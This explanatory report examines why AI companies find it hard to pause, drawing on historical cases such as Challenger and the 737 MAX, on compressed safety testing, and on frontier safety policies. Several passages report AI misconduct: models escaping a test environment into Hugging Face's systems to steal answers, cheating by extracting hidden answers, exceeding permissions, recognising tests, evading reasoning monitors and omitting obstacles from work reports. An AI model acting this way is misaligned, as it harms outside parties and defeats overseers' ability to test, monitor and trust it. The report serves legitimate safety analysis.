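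According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster.

### Staff, customers and announced dates

Employees can overturn a decision by threatening to leave. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and most of the staff threatened to move to Microsoft. Altman was back within five days. A board that wanted a pause would face the same threat if the staff disagreed, though the OpenAI dispute wasn't over a pause. Any employees who left would probably take their knowledge to a rival. Staff opinion can also favour caution. Nolan notes that Anthropic's employees have spoken publicly about the dangers of more powerful AI.

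Customers seem slower to leave than their contracts allow. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter of 2026, when people disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic's revenue still rose by 47% that quarter, from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion. Mowshowitz calls this disappointing by the company's own standards, and it may well have lost business that it would otherwise have won. But slower growth is much less harmful than losing existing customers, and Anthropic's quarter suggests that a company can spend a few months behind its rivals without collapsing.

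An announced date puts a company's reputation at stake. In October 2025, Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached the first goal. A target like this can focus a whole company on meeting the date, and the tests that come last are the easiest thing to shorten. Altman eased some of the pressure by adding that OpenAI might fail completely. Companies can also move release dates, as OpenAI did when it slowed the release of Astra in August despite the competition.

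### Escalation of commitment

People who have chosen a course tend to put more into it when it starts to fail. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. In the classic experiment, from *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a financial officer at an imaginary company with falling profits. Half chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research and development, while the other half read that an earlier officer had already chosen. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had done well over the next five years, and others that it had done badly. Finally, each student divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

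The table shows how much of the $20 million went, on average, to the division that had received the first grant.

| Who made the first choice | After good results | After bad results |
|---|---|---|
| The student | $9.2 million | $13.1 million |
| An earlier officer | $8.4 million | $9.4 million |

Giving more money to a struggling division can be reasonable, because more research might rescue it. That reason applies equally whoever made the first choice. But after bad results, the students who had made the first choice themselves gave $3.6 million more than those who hadn't, compared with only $0.8 million more after good results, so they were probably defending their own decision.

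Later research supports the main finding. The meta-analysis *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) found that people persist more when they are personally responsible for the original decision and when they have already spent more on it.

There is no comparable experiment inside an AI company. Staw's students saw a division losing money, whereas a model that fails a safety test may be about to make a great deal of money, which probably makes it even easier to go on. If the same bias operates, the executive who set the schedule is the worst person to judge a warning. Someone who had no part in the original plan would be a better choice, since the students who inherited a bad decision gave the failing division less than half of the new money.

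### Speed as national policy

Governments can strengthen all of these pressures. The United States' 2025 AI Action Plan describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and aims to remove rules that slow companies down. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects similar statements from across American politics, including one from Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, who said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

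A company is still free to pause, but this makes a rule that binds every company less likely, so one that stops can't expect the law to stop its rivals too. It also gives companies what Arbel and Tokson call a "convenient alibi" for neglecting safety, since they can present haste as a patriotic duty.

The government can also punish a company that sets limits. Anthropic refused to allow all lawful uses of its models, which would have included domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In response, President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using the company's technology, and the defence department designated it a supply chain risk. Nolan reports that the two sides were still in court over this in the autumn, and that Anthropic warned investors that customers might delay purchases or go elsewhere. The dispute was about how the government could use the models,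 not how fast the company built them, but other companies will have noticed how the government responded to a refusal.

Arbel and Tokson argue that the policy rests on a mistake, because knowledge leaks so fast that a leader who speeds up also speeds up its pursuers. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released one only four months later. If Arbel and Tokson are right, a country gains less from rushing than its leaders think. They allow one possible exception, an AI that improves itself so quickly that nobody can catch up, but they doubt this will happen because new technology usually brings diminishing returns. METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck lay ahead makes that doubt harder to defend than it was when they wrote in May 2026.

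### Which of these can a company undo?

The mechanisms differ enormously in how easily anyone can reverse them. The table runs from the most reversible to the least.

| Mechanism | What it takes to reverse it |
|---|---|
| Announced dates | The company names a new date, and loses some credibility |
| Escalation of commitment | Somebody who didn't set the schedule takes over the decision |
| Dependence on the current model | Staff return to an older model at once, but need months or longer to relearn how to work without AI |
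| Loss of staff and customers | The company wins them back over months, or never |
| National policy | A president can change it with an order, but a company can't |
| Computing contracts and debt | The company waits out the terms, which run from 90 days to 20 years, or pays to leave |
| Public listing | Somebody buys back all the shares of a company worth more than a trillion dollars |

The last two are nearly permanent, but they are weak obstacles to a pause of a few weeks for a company with $131 billion in the bank. Dependence on the current model slows the company from the first day of a pause, and it is also the mechanism changing fastest. As models take over more of the research, fewer people will remember how to do it without them, and an older model will be a poorer substitute.

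## What happened in earlier races run against a deadline?

AI companies have stopped work over safety only a few times, and outsiders have seen little of how they decided. Four older cases left much fuller records. In each, people worked to a deadline with a rival in mind and had some reason to stop.

| Case | Rival | Deadline | Reason to stop | Who could stop it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
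| Atomic bomb, 1944–45 | Germany | Potsdam conference, 17 July 1945 | Germany had no bomb | The US president | Work continued |
| Space Shuttle Challenger, 1986 | Europe's Ariane rocket | Launch on 28 January | Cold could stop a seal working | NASA, or the company that made the boosters | NASA launched |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2011–19 | Airbus A320neo | Deliveries promised to airlines | Software could force the nose down | Boeing, or the US aviation regulator | The plane flew until two had crashed |
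| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | The other superpower | 31 October 1958, the date set for stopping | Fallout and the arms race | The US, Soviet and British leaders | Tests stopped for 34 months |

### The atomic bomb without a German rival

The United States set up the Manhattan Project, its wartime atomic bomb programme, because it feared Germany would build a bomb first. Late in 1944, captured papers showed that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the project that year, then resigned. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he had been unhappy about the work all along but stayed because the Germans might have found a shortcut. He was the only scientist to leave for moral reasons, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*.

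In his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", Rotblat recalled why his colleagues had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan and planned to raise their doubts after the war. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. None of these reasons depended on Germany, so they still applied once Germany was no longer a rival. Rotblat's departure had little chance to influence others because American officials told him not to discuss his reasons for leaving, according to an interview summary at Digital Commonwealth.

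The project then had a new deadline. President Truman was due to meet Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam on 17 July 1945, and wanted to know by then whether the bomb worked. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, later testified that the laboratory was under "incredible pressure" to finish before the meeting. His team exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test on 16 July, after waiting about 90 minutes for a storm to pass.

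Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped persuade the government to start the project, wrote a petition dated the next day. He and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had refused surrender terms that the United States had published in detail. The petition went through official channels, and Truman apparently didn't see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

AI companies could also keep hurrying after their original reason for it is gone. If every Chinese developer fell two years behind tomorrow, American companies would still have investors, customers and one another to worry about. But Truman could have ended the Manhattan Project with one order and no fear that a rival would finish first within months, and no AI company is in that position. AI researchers are also much freer than Rotblat was to say in public why they are leaving.

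### The night before the Challenger launch

NASA had once hoped to fly its Space Shuttle every week, and in 1985 it was planning 24 flights a year by 1990. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, found that nine flights in 1985 had already strained the system. NASA had scheduled 15 for 1986. To get Challenger ready that January, technicians took 45 parts from other shuttles.

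Shuttle flights came so close together that NASA reviewed Challenger's readiness while the previous mission was still in orbit. Four days after the review, inspectors finished examining that mission's boosters and found damage to an O-ring, one of the rubber rings that keep hot gas from escaping through the booster joints.

On 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the next morning's launch would be at about −3°C. On the coldest earlier flight, the O-rings had been at 12°C, and more gas had blown past them than on any other flight. The engineers feared that colder rubber would seal too slowly. In a conference call that evening, they advised NASA not to launch below 12°C.

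NASA normally required a contractor to show that its rocket was ready, but this time its managers challenged Thiokol to show that it wasn't. One manager, George Hardy, said Thiokol's recommendation not to launch appalled him. Another, Lawrence Mulloy, objected that NASA had no launch rule for the temperature of the joints, and that a 12°C limit might keep the Shuttle on the ground until April. The engineer Roger Boisjoly couldn't put numbers on the danger when asked.

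Thiokol's staff broke off to confer. A senior executive told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. About half an hour later the company recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Lund later explained the change of mind to the Rogers Commission: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready".

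The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose the engineers' data fit any risk of disaster between 0.5% and 30%. The Shuttle would stay on the ground if NASA needed proof that the risk was below 1% before launching, but it would fly if NASA needed proof that the risk was above 20% before stopping the launch. Nobody could have proved that the joints would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of them held even on the day of the accident.

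Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its advice not to launch, because Hardy had said he wouldn't go against it. The Commission concluded that the company gave way to please a major customer. The officials with the final say never heard about the disagreement, and the launch director testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had. The Commission found no sign that anybody outside NASA had pressed for a launch that day.

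NASA was able to stop a launch, and had called one off earlier that day because of crosswinds, for which it had already set a limit. Waiting a few hours for warmer weather would also have done little harm, and no rival would have gained from it. A new temperature rule, by contrast, could have disrupted the schedule every winter. An AI company may likewise find it easier to delay one release than to admit that its rules should require another test, which would delay every later release.

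### When deviance becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan thought the Commission had put too much weight on managers' misconduct. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argues that managers didn't knowingly break the rules to keep to a schedule. Over several years, engineers and managers had grown used to damage the design was never meant to allow. Each time they found a damaged seal, they studied it, decided that enough margin remained, and flew again. They then judged the next damage against what they had already accepted. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Unlike escalation of commitment, it doesn't require anyone to defend a past decision.

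Much of the Commission's evidence supports her. In its account, managers first failed to recognise the fault, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. Since 1982, NASA had listed the O-rings as parts whose failure could destroy the Shuttle. In July 1985 it formally restricted launches because of O-ring damage, but Mulloy waived the restriction for six flights in a row. The booster team didn't class the damage as an anomaly, so no anomaly reports reached senior managers. Even Boisjoly had been willing to keep flying in warmer weather.

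Vaughan also argues that the final meeting followed NASA's ordinary habits, but the evidence is mixed. Hardy testified that it resembled many earlier discussions, while Lund said he had never known NASA's booster managers to argue that way before. Both men had decisions to defend. The normalisation of deviance explains very well why the shuttle was still flying with a known fault in 1986, but the reversed burden of proof better explains why Thiokol's managers abandoned a clear objection within half an hour.

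The two explanations require different remedies. If warnings failed to reach senior managers, a company should give engineers a direct line to whoever makes the final decision. But senior managers can get used to a fault too, so a company also needs someone to compare the latest results with the original standard.

AI developers are at risk of both problems. A company that catches a model cheating, adds monitoring and releases it may judge the next model against that one, and accept slightly worse behaviour each time. This decline could be even harder to notice than the one at NASA, because engineers there knew the seals were supposed to be undamaged, and nobody has an equally clear standard for how an AI model should behave when it works alone for days.

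### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing faced much closer competition than NASA did. In December 2010 Airbus began offering the A320neo, a version of its popular short-haul jet that burned less fuel. Boeing responded in 2011 by putting new engines on its 737, a design from the 1960s. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by itself. In the version that went into service, one faulty sensor could trigger it.

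Boeing had an early warning in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a wrongful MCAS activation in a simulator and judged that the result would be catastrophic. The company still assumed that airline pilots would react within a few seconds. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two crashes followed, which JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) dates to October 2018 and March 2019. The first, of a Lion Air flight, killed 189 people, and the second, of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killed 157.

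*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, lists production pressure first among five main causes. According to the finding, reprinted in Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, Boeing was under "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo and made extensive efforts to cut costs, keep to the schedule and avoid slowing the production line. Rick Larsen, who chaired the aviation subcommittee, said managers had put countdown clocks in conference rooms, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

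The FAA could have stopped the plane, but it relied on Boeing employees for part of the certification work. The committee also found that the agency had sided with Boeing against the recommendations of its own inspectors. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. China and other countries then grounded the MAX, the United States followed, and American airlines couldn't fly it again for 20 months.

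The committee's evidence shows that Boeing was under pressure, but it doesn't show that Boeing would have built a safe plane without that pressure. Airbus was competing for the same customers and had no comparable crashes. But Boeing was behind Airbus, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the competitor that is behind is the most tempted to cut corners.

The Boeing 737 MAX is probably the closest of the four cases to competition between AI companies. Boeing feared losing customers to a rival with a newer product, and did much of the safety checking itself. But aviation regulators could ground every MAX in the world within days, and nobody can withdraw every copy of an AI model once its developer has published the weights. Two similar crashes also pointed investigators to one system, whereas harm from an AI model may be spread over many users and much harder to trace.

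### The pause in nuclear testing

From November 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped exploding nuclear weapons for almost three years, without a treaty or inspectors. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the pause began amid growing public fear of radioactive fallout. In March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the others did.

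All three countries then hurried to test before the pause. The United States carried out 77 tests in 1958, a record (Fehner and Gosling, 2006, *Battlefield of the Cold War*). The Soviet Union didn't quite finish in time and tested twice in the first three days of November. Eisenhower was annoyed but kept to the pause.

The United States gave up little by stopping at first. Fehner and Gosling quote a participant who said that the American testing system "was tired, tired, tired", and its scientists had enough data to study for at least a year or two. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower let the formal commitment lapse but promised to give notice before testing again. A few days later, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, pledged not to test unless the West did. The pause lasted another 20 months based on those two statements, even though France conducted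 its first nuclear test in February 1960.

The countries also had to decide what counted as a test. After American scientists found that some weapons might not be safe against accidental explosion, Eisenhower ruled that experiments with a tiny nuclear yield were not weapons tests, and Los Alamos carried out 35 of them. Most released less energy than a thousandth of a pound of high explosive. An agreement to pause AI training would need a similar line between a training run and a small experiment.

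Meanwhile, talks on a permanent ban stalled over inspections, and military leaders on both sides pressed for more tests. During a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it set off the first bomb of the new series on 1 September 1961. Ogle (1985), in *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*, puts the total at 45 explosions in 65 days. The explosions were easy to detect, unlike the preparations, which President Kennedy said in the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962) had gone on secretly for many months.

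The United States had tried to keep its Nevada site ready to resume testing within 90 days. It carried out an underground test in two weeks, largely because its scientists had kept working on related projects such as nuclear rockets. But it had dismantled most of its other testing equipment and couldn't begin a series of atmospheric tests until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union. That July, a missile caught fire on its launch pad and contaminated the pad with plutonium.

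Ogle's colleagues, who finished the book after his death, concluded that people and equipment stay ready only if they have closely related, useful work to do. The colleagues wanted testing to continue, so they had reason to stress the difficulties. Fehner and Gosling judge the preparations more favourably. But Kennedy also said his government had studied keeping laboratories on standby and found it impossible. A later programme to keep the country ready for atmospheric tests lapsed in 1975, as the prospect of using it faded.

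The pause probably postponed more tests than it prevented. Burr and Montford count 231 atmospheric tests by the three countries from 1953 to 1958, or about 38 a year. At that rate, they would have held about 160 between November 1958 and the end of 1962. Instead, the two sides held more than 200 tests of all kinds, almost all in the last 16 months. The comparison is rough because the figure of 231 leaves out underground tests, and because testing was speeding up before the pause.

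Kennedy vowed never again to offer a moratorium without inspections. In January 1963 he postponed some underground tests during negotiations, but his *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (Kennedy, 1963) ruled out another indefinite pause. That August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but testing moved underground, and the United States carried out 713 more tests in Nevada by 1992. If countries restricted only the largest AI training runs, developers could similarly put more effort into smaller runs and better methods.

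AI companies would find it much easier than the nuclear laboratories did to stay ready to resume, because their chips and researchers would have other useful work during a pause in training. But that would also make a pause easier to end suddenly. The United States could withstand being caught unprepared by the Soviet tests in 1961 because it already had a large arsenal, and Kennedy judged that the tests alone hadn't given the Soviet Union superiority. An eight-month delay would probably be longer than an American AI company's entire lead.

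## How does a release deadline affect safety testing?

Safety tests come late in an AI company's schedule, so they get less time when an earlier stage overruns and the release date stays fixed. Thiokol's engineers had one evening to argue against launching the space shuttle Challenger. People who test AI models usually have more time than that, though sometimes they have only about a week.

### What testers need

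Testers need a model close to the one customers will get. A few days of late training can change how a model behaves, so a result from an early checkpoint may not hold for the finished model.

Testers also need time to draw out what the model can do. A model that fails at a dangerous task may only have lacked the right instructions or tools, so a failure is weaker evidence than a success. To show that a model can't help somebody build a biological weapon, testers have to try hard to get that help from it in many different ways. If they stop early, the model can look safer than it is.

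Outside testers need more access than a customer account provides. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI answered a questionnaire and provided both the final checkpoint and a version without guardrails, along with the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how similar access helped with an earlier model, GPT-5, when an AI review of its reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose.

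Finally, developers need time to repair what the testers find and then test again, because a repair may fail or break something else.

If training overruns and the release date stays fixed, the first thing lost is the time to test repairs. Suppose a company plans 28 days between finishing a model and releasing it: 12 for tests, 8 for repairs and 8 for testing the repairs. An 8-day overrun leaves no time to test the repairs. A 16-day overrun leaves no time for repairs either, so if the tests find a fault, the company must choose between missing the date and releasing a model it knows to be faulty. A 21-day overrun also cuts the first round of tests from 12 days to 7. Managers can preserve testing time by giving testers an earlier checkpoint, but then the tested model differs from the one the company releases.

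### Shortened tests in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. The model was its first big chance to apply its new rules on catastrophic risks, but testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week, according to a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal reprinted. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process", one person told the Post.

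OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team said that a week was enough to complete the tests but admitted that the timing had been squeezed. The team had held dry runs and arranged for human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with senior executives that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

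The fallback was probably the most valuable part of the plan because it let the company respond to an alarm without missing its release date. But it did not improve the quality of the evidence, and the advisers who reviewed the results had little time to analyse them.

OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. Eleven months after the launch, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the tests and reported that OpenAI was also spending fewer resources on them. Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023, but now sometimes got less than a week. One current tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’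 AI push*. *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race* adds that many tests used earlier versions of a model instead of the final one.

When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety rules. Automated tests can do in days what once took people weeks, so a shorter testing window doesn't prove that the testing is worse. However, automation doesn't justify testing the wrong version of a model.

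Companies also published safety documents late. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI launched its research tool Deep Research in February 2025, and GPT-4.1 in April, before publishing safety reports on them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published its first safety documentation about three weeks later. Google said that the March release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. Tests may be done on time even when the report is late, but outsiders can't tell until the report is published.

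Anthropic delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to allow more time for safety testing. In mid-February 2025, days before the planned release, senior safety staff warned Amodei that without the right safeguards the model might help people make biological weapons. Anthropic was also closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that year that the testing team offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours, in time for the release. Amodei replied that if they did, "you will not do a good job". After almost a week of work with outside biosecurity experts, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared. Anthropic released it slightly late, a delay Amodei called "painful".

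Much of this account comes from Amodei, and a delay of a few days is a small sacrifice. But the two cases differ even though the tests took about a week for both GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's launch date determined how long its tests could last, while Anthropic held its launch until the testers had an answer.

### Testing in 2026

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo has a stake in this because it tests models for AI companies and wants deeper access, but METR's published evaluations support its complaint.

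In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, a minimal set meant to quickly establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR couldn't establish the limit. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and limited information from Anthropic.

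METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measurement of Sol's abilities therefore depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating.

Companies can also influence what outsiders publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on Sol. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary on a later model, Mythos 5.2. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science.

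Some outside assessors are now getting much more time. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four groups, including Apollo, which will have a team of six inside the company for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

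The same month, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 with a system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the two GPT-6.2 models had become easier to persuade to break their rules, and that its changes only partly fixed this. The larger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had. A model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in ordinary use, which makes good results less reassuring. OpenAI does hold some models back, as it did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but it evidently releases others before every open question is settled.

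OpenAI had also used the GPT-6.2 models internally before releasing them. Internal work carries its own risks. In July, two models broke out of OpenAI's test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal answers. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more capable, unreleased model, according to Fortune (2026). Apollo argues that tests on a final checkpoint could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

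METR reported on 26 June that Sol would break the rules of a task to get at hidden answers. Ordinary pre-release testing had therefore provided some warning, even though OpenAI was already working with a stronger model by then.

Under a June 2026 executive order, the US government offers companies a voluntary security review 30 days before release. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, has argued that a policy slowing American releases by even a month could erode the country's lead, according to Captain Compliance's *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing*.

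### How test results age

METR's best-known measure of ability is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, the time horizon of the best models grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months.

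| Time since the test | Growth in the time horizon of the best models |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.05 times |
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |

If a company repeated the six months of testing that GPT-4 got, the results would still help it decide whether to release the tested model, because that model wouldn't have changed. But the best models could by then do tasks 3.2 times as long as when testing began, and the company would learn little from the results about whatever models its own researchers were using. Publication adds to the delay. METR (2026) wrote its observations on an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November. At METR's rate, time horizons grow by about a third in those 47 days.

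The growth rate of METR's time horizon seems fairly solid. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The choice of tasks matters more. When METR (2026) updated its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth over six months from 3.2-fold to 4.1-fold.

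Increasing an AI's time horizon by the same multiple isn't always equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But the irregularity lies between 2 and 30 minutes, so it mostly affects comparisons with older models.

A model's actual time horizon is much less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would raise or lower time horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is more than four months of progress at the current rate. A reliable growth rate is little help to a company deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because that decision depends on the model's actual time horizon.

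### Why capability is getting harder to measure

Tests are becoming too easy to measure models' abilities precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could do so many of METR's tasks that its estimated time horizon of about 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the two ends of that interval are 13 months of progress apart.

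METR has since added longer tasks, but these are expensive to make. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, and within months those tasks could also become too easy to measure what the models can do.

Many important abilities are also hard to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original, easily checked ones. Scores on checkable tasks may therefore exaggerate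 what a model can do in a real research job.

Testing would be even harder if models hid their reasoning. METR used GPT-5's written reasoning to check that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming, but in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If this continues, testers will lose one of their best checks just as the models become more dangerous, and two weeks of testing will reveal less about each new model than it did about the last.

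### Do small, frequent releases teach more?

Some developers think that long tests before release are a poor way to make AI safe. OpenAI sees AI progress as a series of gradually more useful systems, and believes that developers learn to make the next one safe by using the current one. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, said more bluntly in 2023, "You have to get it out and test it with people". NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes this remark and criticises companies for dropping the more cautious approach of keeping products in the lab until they are safe.

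Mehdi is right about many faults. Suppose a model does something harmful once in a million conversations. Testers who run 10,000 conversations have a 1% chance of seeing it. If customers hold 100 million conversations a day, it will happen about 100 times on the first day, and the company can start fixing it. Small steps also leave the company with a recent, well-understood model to fall back on, as OpenAI had with GPT-4o.

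OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face breach and built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But the breach happened during an internal test, so OpenAI didn't need to release anything to learn from it, and it harmed an outside company. Fixing one fault also doesn't prevent others. For example, the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on their work.

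The steps also have to be small and far enough apart to learn from each one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12, by Cotra's figures. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first, but planned to offer it to all paying ChatGPT users within days. A few days is long enough to notice an obvious fault, but not one that takes weeks of use to appear.

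Learning from release works badly when the harm is severe and permanent. If one conversation in a million helps somebody make a biological weapon, a hundred such conversations could happen on the first day before anybody notices. Developers can reasonably leave common, reversible faults for customers to find if they use the time before release to look for rare and disastrous ones. But ruling out a disaster takes a lot of time, so developers on a tight deadline are likely to cut the tests that customers can't do for them.

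## What have AI companies promised about stopping, and how have the promises changed?

A company that decides in advance when it will stop doesn't have to argue about it in the last week before a release. Several AI companies have published promises about when they will stop, mostly in frontier safety policies, which set out the safeguards required for models with particular capabilities. The policies name capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company should strengthen its safeguards or stop. Since 2018 the promises have become much more detailed, but companies have made more of them depend on what their rivals do.

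### From OpenAI's charter to the Seoul commitments

As early as April 2018, OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did, and to start helping that project. OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and feared that the last stage of developing it would become a race with no time for safety. The promise would typically take effect when the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious, so it could avoid stopping by deciding that no rival qualified.

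Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as Anthropic's models became more capable. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the central clause, in which Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures.

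The policy had an exception from the start, and Anthropic soon widened it, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

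Between those two versions, in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risk below them. The promise covered training as well as release, and made no exception for a company whose rivals were careless. But each company set its own thresholds, and no regulator could punish a company that broke its promise.

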